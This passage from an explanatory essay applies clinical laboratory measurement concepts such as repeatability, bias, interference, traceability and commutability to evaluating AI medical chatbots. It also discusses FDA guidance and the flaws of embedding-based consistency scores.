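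Li (2026) developed a continuous version of this check in *Who Drifted*. Between grading new answers, the judge regularly regrades a fixed set that people have already graded. If the gap between its grades and the human grades changes, a judge alarm goes off. A separate alarm goes off when scores on new answers fall. If both go off close together, Li's rule is to treat the judge as the cause, because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. A real decline in the model at the same time would therefore go unnoticed until someone had dealt with the judge.

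The alarms have to allow for repeated checking. Li found that the common method of running an ordinary 5% significance test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of sequences in which nothing had changed. Li uses a statistic that works like a gambler's winnings from bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks.

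Li tested the system on two real changes to a judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter prompt, the system did so in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. Errors can occur because a changed judge also lowers the scores of new answers, which can set off the model alarm first. The judge therefore has to regrade the fixed answers often enough to set off the judge alarm before the model alarm.

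Regrading a fixed set of answers cannot reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the mix of cases changes, for instance when users start asking about something new. Its grades for the old answers would stay the same. To detect the drop in agreement, an evaluator needs to have people grade a sample of recent answers from time to time, then compare their grades with the judge's.

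## Testing whether a repeatable score is correct and useful

A control chart shows whether a test has changed, so a test that was wrong when it went into service can stay wrong without triggering an alarm. The developer of a glucose test must also compare its results with a reference, find the lowest and highest concentrations it can measure, and check which other substances in the blood affect its results. These checks, together with precision, make up analytical validation. Some of them apply to AI models almost unchanged, while others have AI versions that share little with the original beyond the name.

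| Element | What a laboratory checks | Nearest AI test | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Average result against a reference value | Answers against an answer key | Exact if the key comes from a better measurement, otherwise partial |
| Detection limit | Lowest concentration it can tell from zero | Lowest ability it can tell from guessing | Partial |
| Measuring range | Concentrations at which results are valid | Scores between guessing and the benchmark's ceiling | Partial |
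| Linearity | Whether results rise in proportion to concentration | Whether grades fall in proportion to planted errors | Partial for a judge, only verbal for a benchmark score |
| Interference | Whether other substances change the result | Whether irrelevant details in a prompt change the answer | Exact in method, partial in coverage |
| Specificity | Whether the test responds only to glucose | Whether a benchmark rewards only the intended ability | Only verbal |

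### Bias, range and linearity

Some AI products estimate a quantity that doctors can measure more accurately by another method. For example, a model might use an ultrasound video to estimate what share of the heart's blood each beat pumps out. The developer can scan the same 100 patients with MRI as a reference and calculate the average difference, as a laboratory would for glucose. In both fields, the average can hide errors that cancel out. If the model reads five points too high for weak hearts and five too low for strong ones, the average difference could be zero, so the developer has to check the difference separately at each level of heart function.

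Opposite errors can also cancel when the answers are categories. If 100 of 200 patients have diabetes, a model that misses ten of them and wrongly diagnoses ten others still reports the correct total. The evaluator should give the rates of both missed and false diagnoses.

To find a detection limit, a laboratory measures blanks, which contain none of the substance, and samples that contain very little. Only 5% of blanks should give a reading above the limit of blank:

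limit of blank = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × their standard deviation

The detection limit is the lowest concentration that gives a reading above the limit of blank 95% of the time.

On a benchmark of 100 four-option questions, the equivalent of a blank is a model that guesses at random. It scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the limit of blank is about 32%. To exceed that limit 95% of the time, a model has to know about 18 of the answers and guess the other 82. Random guessing is only a partial match for a blank, because real guessing is rarely uniform. If the right option tends to be the longest, a model can score well above 25% without understanding the questions. Running the model on the options without the questions gives a more realistic blank.

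Tests for rare failures also have a detection limit. An evaluator who finds no harmful answers among 200 cannot conclude that the rate is zero, because a model with a true rate of 1.5% would produce none in about 5% of such tests.

A benchmark's ceiling corresponds to the upper end of an analyser's range. In the formula that NIST uses to relate ability to success, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 on items of difficulty 0 raises its score from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 5 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about one item in 100. Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling. If three of 100 keyed answers are wrong, a model that is always right scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% may have seen the key in training.

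When a sample's concentration is above a test's measuring range, a laboratory dilutes the sample, measures it again and multiplies the result by the dilution factor. Evaluators can't do this with a model that is too capable for a benchmark to measure. They can write harder items, but they have to run some models on both the original and harder items to link the two scales.

Linearity transfers less well to AI evaluation. A laboratory tests it by mixing a high sample with a low one in known proportions. Equal parts of plasma at 2 and 22 mmol/L should give a reading of 12, and three parts of the low sample to one of the high should give 7. Evaluators cannot mix a strong model with a weak one to get an ability halfway between. They could send half the items to each model, but that would give the average of the two scores on any benchmark, so it would not show whether the benchmark is linear.

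The test does work for a judge that is supposed to penalise errors. The evaluator makes copies of the same answer with zero, two, four and six planted errors, and checks whether the grade falls in equal steps. If the grades are 10, 9, 4 and 4, a one-point difference between two models could reflect two errors or less than one, depending on where the models' grades fall on the scale.

### Interference and specificity

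Substances other than glucose can change a glucose result, as high doses of vitamin C do in some tests. To measure the effect, a laboratory splits a sample, adds the suspected substance to one half and the same volume of plain solvent to the other, and compares the results. Adding solvent to the second half dilutes both halves equally.

An evaluator can use this design by adding an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's taste in music, to one copy of each prompt and neutral text of the same length to another. Suppose a model is right on 180 of 200 cases with the original prompts, 178 with the neutral text and 168 with the irrelevant details. The extra length accounts for two of the lost cases, and the irrelevant details account for the other ten. Each version needs several runs to separate these effects from random variation.

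Interference testing is harder to make complete for generative AI models than for laboratory tests. Laboratories work from a list of substances that commonly interfere with tests, including haemoglobin from burst blood cells, fats and widely used drugs. No such list exists for sentences, so a good result applies only to the kinds of detail that the evaluator tried. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers of AI medical devices, limits the task to changes in input that a developer can reasonably foresee. Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant in each case, because a patient's job, for example, may have no bearing on one diagnosis but be the main clue to another.

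A test has analytical specificity if it responds only to the substance it is meant to measure. (Diagnostic specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is a different property.) Some older glucose meters used an enzyme that also reacts with maltose, another sugar. Patients who had received a certain dialysis fluid could get falsely high readings and then be given too much insulin.

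A laboratory can check whether a glucose test mistakes maltose for glucose by testing a sample that contains maltose but no glucose. A reasoning benchmark may similarly reward memory if the model saw the items in training. The equivalent test would require a model that has memory but no reasoning, which nobody can supply. Items the model has not seen reduce the role of memory, but they may still reward reading skill or familiarity with exam formats. Evaluators therefore need a different kind of evidence to show that a benchmark measures only reasoning.

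### What an answer key is traceable to

JCGM calls a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. That reference can be a reference material, which is stable and uniform enough for laboratories to rely on its assigned value. For glucose, the chain can start with a certified batch of nearly pure glucose. A reference laboratory uses the batch to calibrate its best method, then uses that method to assign a value to the manufacturer's calibrator, which sets the scale of the hospital's analyser. Every link adds uncertainty. If three links contribute 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5%, the total is √(0.5² + 1.0² + 1.5²), or 1.9%.

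The correct answer can also depend on which guideline the answer key follows. For example, a fasting glucose of 5.8 mmol/L is above the American Diabetes Association's threshold of 5.6 but below the World Health Organization's threshold of 6.1. If the key is based on the first threshold, a model that calls the result normal may be using the second. The evaluator can fix this item by naming the guideline in the question. Otherwise, the evaluator will mark a defensible answer as an error, and repeating the run will not reveal the problem.

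The FDA calls the answer key a reference standard and defines it as "the best available representative truth" about each patient or case. Developers should describe how they established it, how uncertain it is, and how they handled unclear cases. If it came from clinicians, developers should also report how many there were, their qualifications, how they were blinded, how disagreements were settled, and how much their judgments varied.

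Such a description partly serves as a traceability statement, but the chain often ends with somebody's judgement. In slides on testing generative AI, FDA scientists list "subjective and highly variable" among the disadvantages of expert annotations. Answer keys based on a biopsy, or on what later happened to the patient, are usually better. They are also harder to get, and they don't exist for some questions, such as whether a chatbot explained a result kindly.

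### Whether benchmark items behave like real requests

A control or reference material is commutable if it behaves like a patient's sample. Freeze-drying or preservatives can make it behave differently. To check, a laboratory measures both the material and a set of patients' samples with two methods. Suppose method B reads 0.1 mmol/L higher than method A on average for patients' samples, with differences from −0.1 to +0.3, but 0.8 higher for the control. The control is then not commutable, and a laboratory that used it to adjust B to match A would subtract 0.8 from every result, leaving patients' results about 0.7 too low.

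The same check works for AI, with cases in place of samples and models in place of methods. An evaluator runs several models on the benchmark and on a random sample of real requests, and grades both the same way. If one model leads another by 6 points on the benchmark but trails it by 4 on real requests, a hospital should not use the benchmark to choose between them. This check is probably the most useful laboratory idea that AI evaluators rarely borrow by name. People must grade real requests, which is work that benchmarks are meant to avoid, but a modest sample is enough to expose a large discrepancy.

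There are good reasons to expect discrepancies. A typical exam question contains every fact the reader needs and has one right answer, but a worried patient may misspell a drug's name or mention the most important symptom three messages late. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy for makers of medical software, reports that FDA sees three weaknesses in public benchmarks: contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness. Contamination means that the test items were in the model's training data, which makes them unlike a new patient's request. Saturation means that the best models have reached the top of the scoring range.

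In the 2025 draft, FDA recommends that developers clean test data only in the ways the finished device will clean real inputs. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. These steps make test cases more like real ones but do not replace a direct comparison.

### Measuring "reasoning" without a reference method

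Assessing bias and commutability requires knowing the correct value. Nobody has a reference method for measuring reasoning, just as psychologists have none for intelligence or anxiety. Psychologists instead collect evidence of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted a framework from political science with four levels:

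1. The background concept is everything that people mean by a term.
2. The systematized concept is one specific formulation, usually with an explicit definition.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces results, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for graders.
4. The measurements are the results for individual outputs.

In the paper's example, the background concept covers every possible meaning of "demeaning text." Researchers might choose a definition and break it down into language patterns, such as comparing a social group to animals, objects or a disease. They could then train a classifier to find these patterns, and its yes-or-no labels would be the measurements.

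For a glucose test, the second level is a one-line definition of the measurand. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip this level. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping that relied on crowdworkers. Without a precise definition, the workers had to use their own ideas of a stereotype, which may have contradicted one another. JCGM's vocabulary calls the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, so better graders and more runs cannot reduce it.

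Separating the levels also distinguishes disagreements about a concept from disagreements about how to measure it. One team might define clinical reasoning as ranking the possible diagnoses correctly, and another as revising the ranking sensibly when a new result arrives. Doctors and patients can join this debate about the concept without knowing anything about software. Whether a particular set of items captures the second definition is a question about measurement, for which Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence.

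Face validity means the test looks reasonable, and content validity means it covers every relevant aspect of the concept. A benchmark that never supplies new test results partway through a case would lack content validity for the second team. Convergent validity means the scores agree with other validated measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity means they are not closely related to measures of something else. Predictive validity means the scores predict a related outcome, such as errors in a hospital. Researchers can also check whether the results fit well-supported hypotheses about the concept, and what happens when people use the scores.

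The framework is sound, but the paper is a short conceptual argument with no experiment, and some of the evidence the framework requires is hard to get. Showing convergent validity requires a validated measure, which may not exist. Two benchmarks can also agree because the same models memorised both. Discriminant validity is hard to show because strong models tend to do well at almost everything. Predictive evidence is probably the most persuasive for a buyer, because a forecast can be proved wrong.

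Wallach and colleagues warn against applying human competency tests to models without rethinking them. This warning bears directly on the FDA's latest ideas.

### The FDA's position

The FDA's January 2025 draft covers both traditions. FDA writes that devices estimating defined measurements with accepted reference methods "may need a precision study" of repeatability and reproducibility. Devices that resemble surveys and measure something less well defined may need evidence of construct validity. Software that estimates glucose from a sensor would belong to the first group, and a chatbot that rates depression from a conversation would probably belong to the second. FDA adds that, for devices without a specific rule, repeatability and reproducibility studies can still help its reviewers quantify the uncertainty of the outputs.

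"May need" is weak wording, and even "should" in FDA guidance means that something is recommended, not required. The document was also still a draft in October 2026. FDA had made the final version a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

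In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said it is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating generative AI medical devices, modelled on how clinicians earn and keep their credentials. A device that accepts open-ended questions cannot be tested on every request, just as examiners do not test a doctor on every situation that might arise. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the approach would combine benchmarking outside the clinic with confirmation in clinical settings, and the amount of evidence would depend on the device's use and risk.

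Innolitics lists ten elements for the benchmarks. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the device's scope and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical proficiency, two concern generalizability and one concerns agents. The laboratory's checks of repeatability and reproducibility fall under only one of the ten, a generalizability element called "robustness, reliability, reproducibility", which includes repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of inputs and long conversations.

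The paper has no regulatory force. The FDA's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these approaches. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. The FDA received more than 500, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's November news article *GenAI*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

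Formal rules could take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already know. Lenz's more serious objection is that pass limits should follow from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. The objection seems right, because a reproducibility figure is of little use without a limit to compare it with.

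### Testing a model like an assay or like a doctor

| | Like an assay | Like a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators test | One defined quantity, many times | A broad sample of skills, then performance in realistic settings |
| Standard of comparison | A value from a better method | The consensus of a panel, or a typical clinician |
| What it does well | Separates scatter, bias and drift | Covers judgement, communication and knowing when to refer a patient |
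| What it misses | Tasks without a right value | Inconsistency, unless evaluators repeat the cases |

An exam result is evidence of a doctor's competence partly because of what examiners can assume about people. Someone who can work out a difficult insulin dose can almost certainly convert units, and has also spent years working under supervision. A model may work out the dose but fail to convert units, so passing a sample of questions is weaker evidence that it can answer others. A fault in a model also affects everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

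An assay-style study is of little use for evaluating a model's answer to a patient who asks whether to worry about a lump, because there is no true numerical value to compare the answer with, and two quite different answers may both be good.

The two approaches fit together well because evaluators can give a model the same case 20 times without it remembering earlier attempts, which examiners cannot do with a doctor. Suppose an exam contains 50 emergencies and the pass mark is 48. A model that handles each emergency correctly 90% of the time has an 11% chance of passing in a single sitting. If its developer could run the exam ten times and submit the best result, that chance would rise to 69%. A better model, with a success rate of 97%, would fail a single sitting 19% of the time. Running every case 20 times would reduce the standard deviation of each model's measured success rate to less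 than one percentage point, making the two models easy to tell apart.

A developer of a diabetes chatbot could therefore start with a clinician's list of skills and decide which ones have a defined right answer. Unit conversions and insulin doses do, so the developer can measure their bias and scatter as a laboratory would. Whether a scripted case is an emergency usually has a right answer too, and the developer can report how often the chatbot misses each case. Human graders need to score explanations and reassurance against a rubric, but the chatbot should still answer every question several times, since one good explanation does not show that the next patient will get one too. The developer should fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

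All of these tests should be run on the finished product. According to Covington, the FDA's view is that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. Laboratories similarly validate the whole measurement procedure, because a good light detector does not guarantee an accurate glucose result.

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets and supply expert graders. Shared test sets would let reviewers compare devices directly, much as proficiency testing lets organisers compare laboratories. Keeping the test items secret would make it harder for developers to train on them.

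### Clinical validation

Analytical evidence shows how closely an output matches a reference, while clinical validation shows how the output relates to patients' health. Doctors use a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L as a threshold for diabetes partly because retinal damage becomes much more common at around that level. Researchers could only discover this by comparing the health of people with different glucose results, not by studying an analyser's precision or bias.

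The mix of patients also changes what a result means. Suppose a model flags urgent messages, and on a test set of 100 urgent and 100 ordinary messages it gets 95% of each kind right. Of the 100 messages it flags, 95 are urgent. In a clinic where only 1% of messages are urgent, 10,000 messages would include 100 urgent ones. The model would flag 95 of those and 495 ordinary ones, so only 16% of the messages it flagged would be urgent. Nurses might well start to ignore it, even though its error rates are the same.

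Users affect the outcome too. If a doctor alone diagnoses 85 of 100 cases correctly and a device alone diagnoses 90, the doctor using the device may still get only 85 right, because the doctor may overrule the device whenever their diagnoses differ. For tools that help doctors interpret images, the FDA therefore usually relies on reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the device.

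In the 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings, each of which leaves some questions unanswered. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour.

| Approach | What happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes inputs from past patients | What those patients would have said to its follow-up questions |
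| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs do not affect care | How staff and patients would respond to it |
| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Whether real patients behave like the actors |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | Whether its advice improved anyone's health |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients under a plan set in advance | How later versions will perform |

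The FDA would scale the evidence it requires to the harm a device could do, so not every device would need a prospective study. For example, a tool that suggests a cream for a poison ivy rash can do less damage than one that adjusts insulin.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly favours this trade and argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a product. That is true, but monitoring detects a harmful fault only after patients have been exposed to it, so the trade is easier to defend for the poison ivy tool than for the insulin tool. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them in practice.

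Clinical evidence cannot replace analytical evidence. A trial of a diabetes chatbot might take a year, and the developer may update the underlying model several times in that time, so repeating the trial after each update would be impractical. The developer can rerun the benchmark within days, but getting the same score as before is reassuring only if an update affects the model's answers to benchmark items and to patients' requests in a similar way.

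## Scoring open-ended outputs, where the comparison with an assay fails

Unlike a glucose result, a chatbot's answer is not a number, so evaluators must first choose a rule for scoring each answer or pair of answers. Any standard deviation or correlation describes those scores, and a different rule can give a very different result for the same text.

### Properties without a size

Nominal properties, such as a blood group or the species of a bacterium, have no size, so two blood groups can only be the same or different. Slides on the revision of the metrology vocabulary from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, include a definition under which people can compare nominal properties "only by equivalence". ISO/IEC's draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition keeps the existing definition of measurement but adds notes on the growing importance of nominal properties.

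Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues (2018), in *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences*, supplied most of the draft's new terms. They call the process of finding a nominal property's value an examination instead of a measurement. Repeatability still has a meaning for examinations. The laboratory repeats the examination under the same conditions and reports how widely the results spread over the categories, for which Nordin and colleagues suggest two statistics:

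Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

index of qualitative variation = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pᵢ²)

In these formulas, pᵢ is the share of results in category i and K is the number of categories that occurred. The entropy and the index are both zero if all the results are the same, but they can disagree about which of two procedures is more consistent. In an example from the vocabulary, one procedure gives A six times, B twice, and C and D once each, while another gives A six times and B four times. The entropy is lower for the second procedure (0.97 against 1.57), but the index is lower for the first (0.77 against 0.96). An evaluator should therefore choose the statistic in advance. The share of pairs of results that differ, 64% for the first procedure and 53% for the second, is probably the easiest to explain to a user.

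These statistics suit a model that picks a diagnosis from a fixed list, but they cannot be applied directly to free text, because almost every paragraph would be its own category. Someone first has to decide which paragraphs are equivalent, and for what purpose.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what a fasting glucose of 5.8 mmol/L means, and the developer repeats the question ten times. All ten answers call the result slightly high. Eight suggest repeating the test and two suggest starting a drug. No two answers have the same wording, and their length averages 120 words with a standard deviation of 18.

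| Scoring rule | Repeatability of the ten answers |
|---|---|
| Same text | 0% of pairs agree |
| Same description of the glucose result | 100% of pairs agree |
| Same advice | 64% of pairs agree |
| Number of words | CV of 15% |

The choice of scoring rule determines the measurand. All four figures are correct, but only the third would show the developer that patients get conflicting advice.

A rubric grade from 1 to 5 also comes from a scoring rule. Grades have an order, so metrologists count them as ordinal quantities. According to slides from IMEKO, the international measurement confederation, differences between ordinal quantities have no physical meaning. Going from 1 to 2 might mean that a dangerous error is gone, while going from 4 to 5 might mean that the style is more polished. A standard deviation treats these two steps as equal, so an evaluator who reports one should also publish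 how many answers received each grade.

### Scoring meaning with embeddings

Grading is slow, so researchers often compare texts automatically. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, which acts like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

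cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) built a set of consistency scores on this measure. They took their definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices. They tested the scores on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, rewritten so that the model had to supply the diagnosis, and 90 unpublished cases of rare disease. They gave each case to three models, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B, using five prompts. Each prompt asked for a different style of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses or updating probabilities by Bayes' rule. They ran every combination of case, model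 and prompt 100 times, which produced 912,000 answers.

The temperature was 0.5, and the software drew each token from the 30 most likely. Shyr and colleagues then calculated four scores, each with a maximum of 1.

Semantic repeatability compares the answers to one prompt. If cos(eᵣ, eₛ) is the cosine between the embeddings of runs r and s, then

semantic repeatability = (1 + average of cos(eᵣ, eₛ) over all pairs of runs) ÷ 2

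Semantic reproducibility compares prompts. Shyr and colleagues first average the 100 embeddings for each prompt p into one arrow, ēₚ, and then calculate

semantic reproducibility = (1 + average of cos(ēₚ, ē_q) over all pairs of prompts) ÷ 2

The two internal scores ignore the meaning of the answers and use the probabilities from which the software draws each token. The entropy of these probabilities is zero if one token is certain and log₂ 30, or 4.9, if all 30 are equally likely. Shyr and colleagues average the entropy over all the tokens in an answer and then over the runs, which gives H̄ for each prompt:

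internal repeatability = 1 − H̄ ÷ log₂ 30

internal reproducibility = 1 − (average difference in H̄ between prompts) ÷ log₂ 30

The results depended on the model, the prompt and the cases. ChatGPT-4 had higher semantic repeatability with the Bayesian prompt on both sets of cases. Two prompts substantially lowered internal repeatability for ChatGPT-4o-mini, but it was otherwise broadly similar. Llama 3.2-1B had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model may be less prone to overfit to a prompt's pattern. Another possibility is that a weak model writes similar, generic text whatever the prompt.

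Repeatability scores varied less for the rare diseases than for the exam questions, but that does not mean the responses were less variable, which is how Shyr and colleagues summarise the result. Five prompts that all score 0.80 have less variable scores than five that range from 0.90 to 0.98, but their answers are less repeatable.

The paper's most quoted finding will probably be that consistency did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. The paper could test this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, using labels from an earlier study in which physicians had reviewed the model's answers. With four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. With the intuitive-reasoning prompt, correctly diagnosed cases had higher internal repeatability. Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy.

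The practical advice to report consistency and accuracy separately is sound, but the two cannot be wholly unrelated. A model that names the right diagnosis in 95 of 100 runs must give the same diagnosis in at least 90% of pairs of runs, while a model that is right in only 50 can give the same diagnosis in at most half of them. A consistency score that hardly reflects this difference may mostly measure the wording of the reasoning rather than the diagnosis.

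### How the formulas can mislead

The rescaling makes answers look more alike. A cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.9, and a cosine of 0, which should mean two texts have nothing in common, becomes 0.5. The order of the scores stays the same, but the gaps between them halve. An evaluator should report the original cosine, along with the cosine between answers to different questions on the same topic. If that baseline is 0.7, a cosine of 0.8 between repeated answers is not impressive.

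Internal repeatability has a more serious flaw, because low entropy within a run does not imply agreement between runs. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Lupus" or "Sarcoidosis", each with a probability of one half, and then writes 99 tokens with no uncertainty. The choice of diagnosis has an entropy of 1 and the other tokens have none, so the average is 0.01 and the score is 0.998. Yet two runs give different diagnoses half the time. Another model that always diagnoses lupus, but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every token, has an average entropy of 1 and scores only 0.80.

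The internal reproducibility score can miss complete disagreement between diagnoses. If one prompt always leads to lupus and another always leads to sarcoidosis, the score is still a perfect 1 when both answers have the same average entropy.

Semantic reproducibility is flawed because it averages the runs before comparing the prompts. In the ISO model, reproducibility variance includes repeatability variance, so results cannot agree better across conditions than within them. Averaging removes most of the variation within each prompt. If answers to the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.6 and changing the prompt made no difference, semantic reproducibility would be 0.80 with one run per prompt, the same as semantic repeatability, but 0.99 with 30 runs. The model is equally inconsistent in both cases, and a user still gets a single answer.

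Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) obtained a result of this kind in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. They took 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from Reddit discussions, such as whether the virus can pass to a baby through breastfeeding. They asked each model every question and five rephrasings of it, 30 times each, for a total of 5,400 answers. Both models ran at their default temperature of 1.0.

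GPT-5 scored 0.932 for semantic repeatability and 0.962 for semantic reproducibility. Reproducibility was higher on 13 of the 15 questions, as if the model were more consistent when the question changed than when it stayed the same. Dalla Pria and colleagues warn that averaging smooths out variation between runs and may raise the reproducibility score.

The published figures are enough to estimate how much. For embeddings of length 1 and R runs per prompt,

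cosine between single answers = cosine between averages × (1 ÷ R + (R − 1) ÷ R × cosine within a prompt)

The estimates below assume that answers to a rephrased question vary as much as answers to the original one.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic repeatability | 0.932 | 0.968 |
| Semantic reproducibility, comparing averages | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| Semantic reproducibility, comparing single answers (estimate) | 0.90 | 0.94 |

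With individual answers, reproducibility is lower than repeatability for both models, as it should be. Evaluators can avoid the problem by comparing individual answers across prompts from the start.

Other scores in use are not interchangeable with these. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each answer with the average of all the answers, including that one. In the example with 30 runs and a cosine of 0.6 between pairs, this score would be 0.78. A threshold for "good consistency" from one paper therefore does not apply to a score from another.

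Scores also depend on the embedding model. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands language models recommend, used three embedding models on answers about corporate reputation. About 40% of pairs of answers agreed in meaning under some of the embedding models but not others. Dalla Pria and colleagues compared four embedding models and found ICCs between them of 0.714 to 0.940, which they rate as moderate to excellent. But those ICCs describe the average of the four, while their main results came from one. Converted to a single embedding model, the ICCs range from 0.38 to 0.80. The lowest is for Gemini's repeatability, so a ranking of the 15 questions by how consistently Gemini answers them would depend heavily on which embedding model was used.

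### One digit or one word

Even a perfectly stable cosine similarity may not measure whether two answers mean the same thing to a patient, which is a question of construct validity. Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks for a reminder of the doctor's instructions, and the correct answer is "Take 5 mg of warfarin each evening and do not take ibuprofen with it."

| Another answer | Words of the correct answer it keeps | Same instructions? |
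|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg of warfarin each evening and do not take ibuprofen with it. | 13 of 14 | No, ten times the dose |
| Take 5 mg of warfarin each evening and do take ibuprofen with it. | 13 of 14 | No, a dangerous combination |
| Your evening warfarin dose is 5 mg; avoid ibuprofen. | 5 of 14 | Yes |

Embedding models do more than count words, but they make similar mistakes. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found that, on average, they captured numerical details only slightly better than chance. They also treated 8% and 0.08 as different. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to one of two copies of a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between them. Negating one of them raised it to 0.98, so the contradiction scored as more similar than the near copy. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025)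 calls this weakness negation blindness.

Removing stopwords, common words such as "the", can make this problem worse. Both Shyr and colleagues and Dalla Pria and colleagues removed them before calculating the embeddings. Widely used lists of English stopwords include "not". With such a list, the correct answer and the one that recommends ibuprofen would become identical. Dalla Pria and colleagues sensibly repeated their analysis with the stopwords left in.

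Using a language model to compare the answers is of limited help. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested models on pairs of reports that differed by a small negation, such as "back muscle spasm" and "no back muscle spasm". Llama 3.1 performed best overall but still tended to score such pairs too high for similarity.

The best fix is to extract the facts that matter from each answer before comparing the answers. For the warfarin answers, the fields could be the drug, the dose, the frequency and whether ibuprofen is allowed. Evaluators can then calculate a bias and standard deviation for the dose, and use kappa or simple agreement for the ibuprofen field. They also need to check the extraction against human readers, and the comparison will miss any dangerous statement outside the chosen fields.

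### Asking experts whether answers are equivalent

The alternative is to ask people who can judge the consequences of a difference between answers. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) rejected embeddings for this reason in *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*. They asked ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each of 79 questions five times, in a fresh browser session every time, and collected 1,185 answers.

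Two thoracic surgeons read the five answers to each question together. They treated answers as equivalent if a patient would come away with the same understanding or expectations, whatever the wording. A question counted as reproducible only if all five answers were equivalent. (In laboratory terms this is closer to repeatability, since the question and the platform stayed the same.)

| Platform | Questions with five equivalent answers | 95% interval |
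|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76 of 79 (96.2%) | 89.4% to 98.7% |
| Claude | 70 of 79 (88.6%) | 79.7% to 93.9% |
| Gemini | 76 of 79 (96.2%) | 89.4% to 98.7% |

The difference between platforms was not statistically significant. These percentages resemble the scores of 0.93 to 0.97 in the bird flu study, but their meaning is much clearer. A patient advocate can understand that nine of 79 questions got answers that conflicted in some important way, and can ask to see those nine.

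The result depends on the number of repeats. If deviations were equally likely on every question, 96.2% would correspond to about one deviant answer in 130, and 88.6% to about one in 40. With 20 repeats instead of five, the figures would fall to about 86% and 62%. They would fall less if deviations came mainly from a few difficult questions, which seems more likely. Evaluators who use this rule should therefore state the number of repeats and compare only studies that used the same number.

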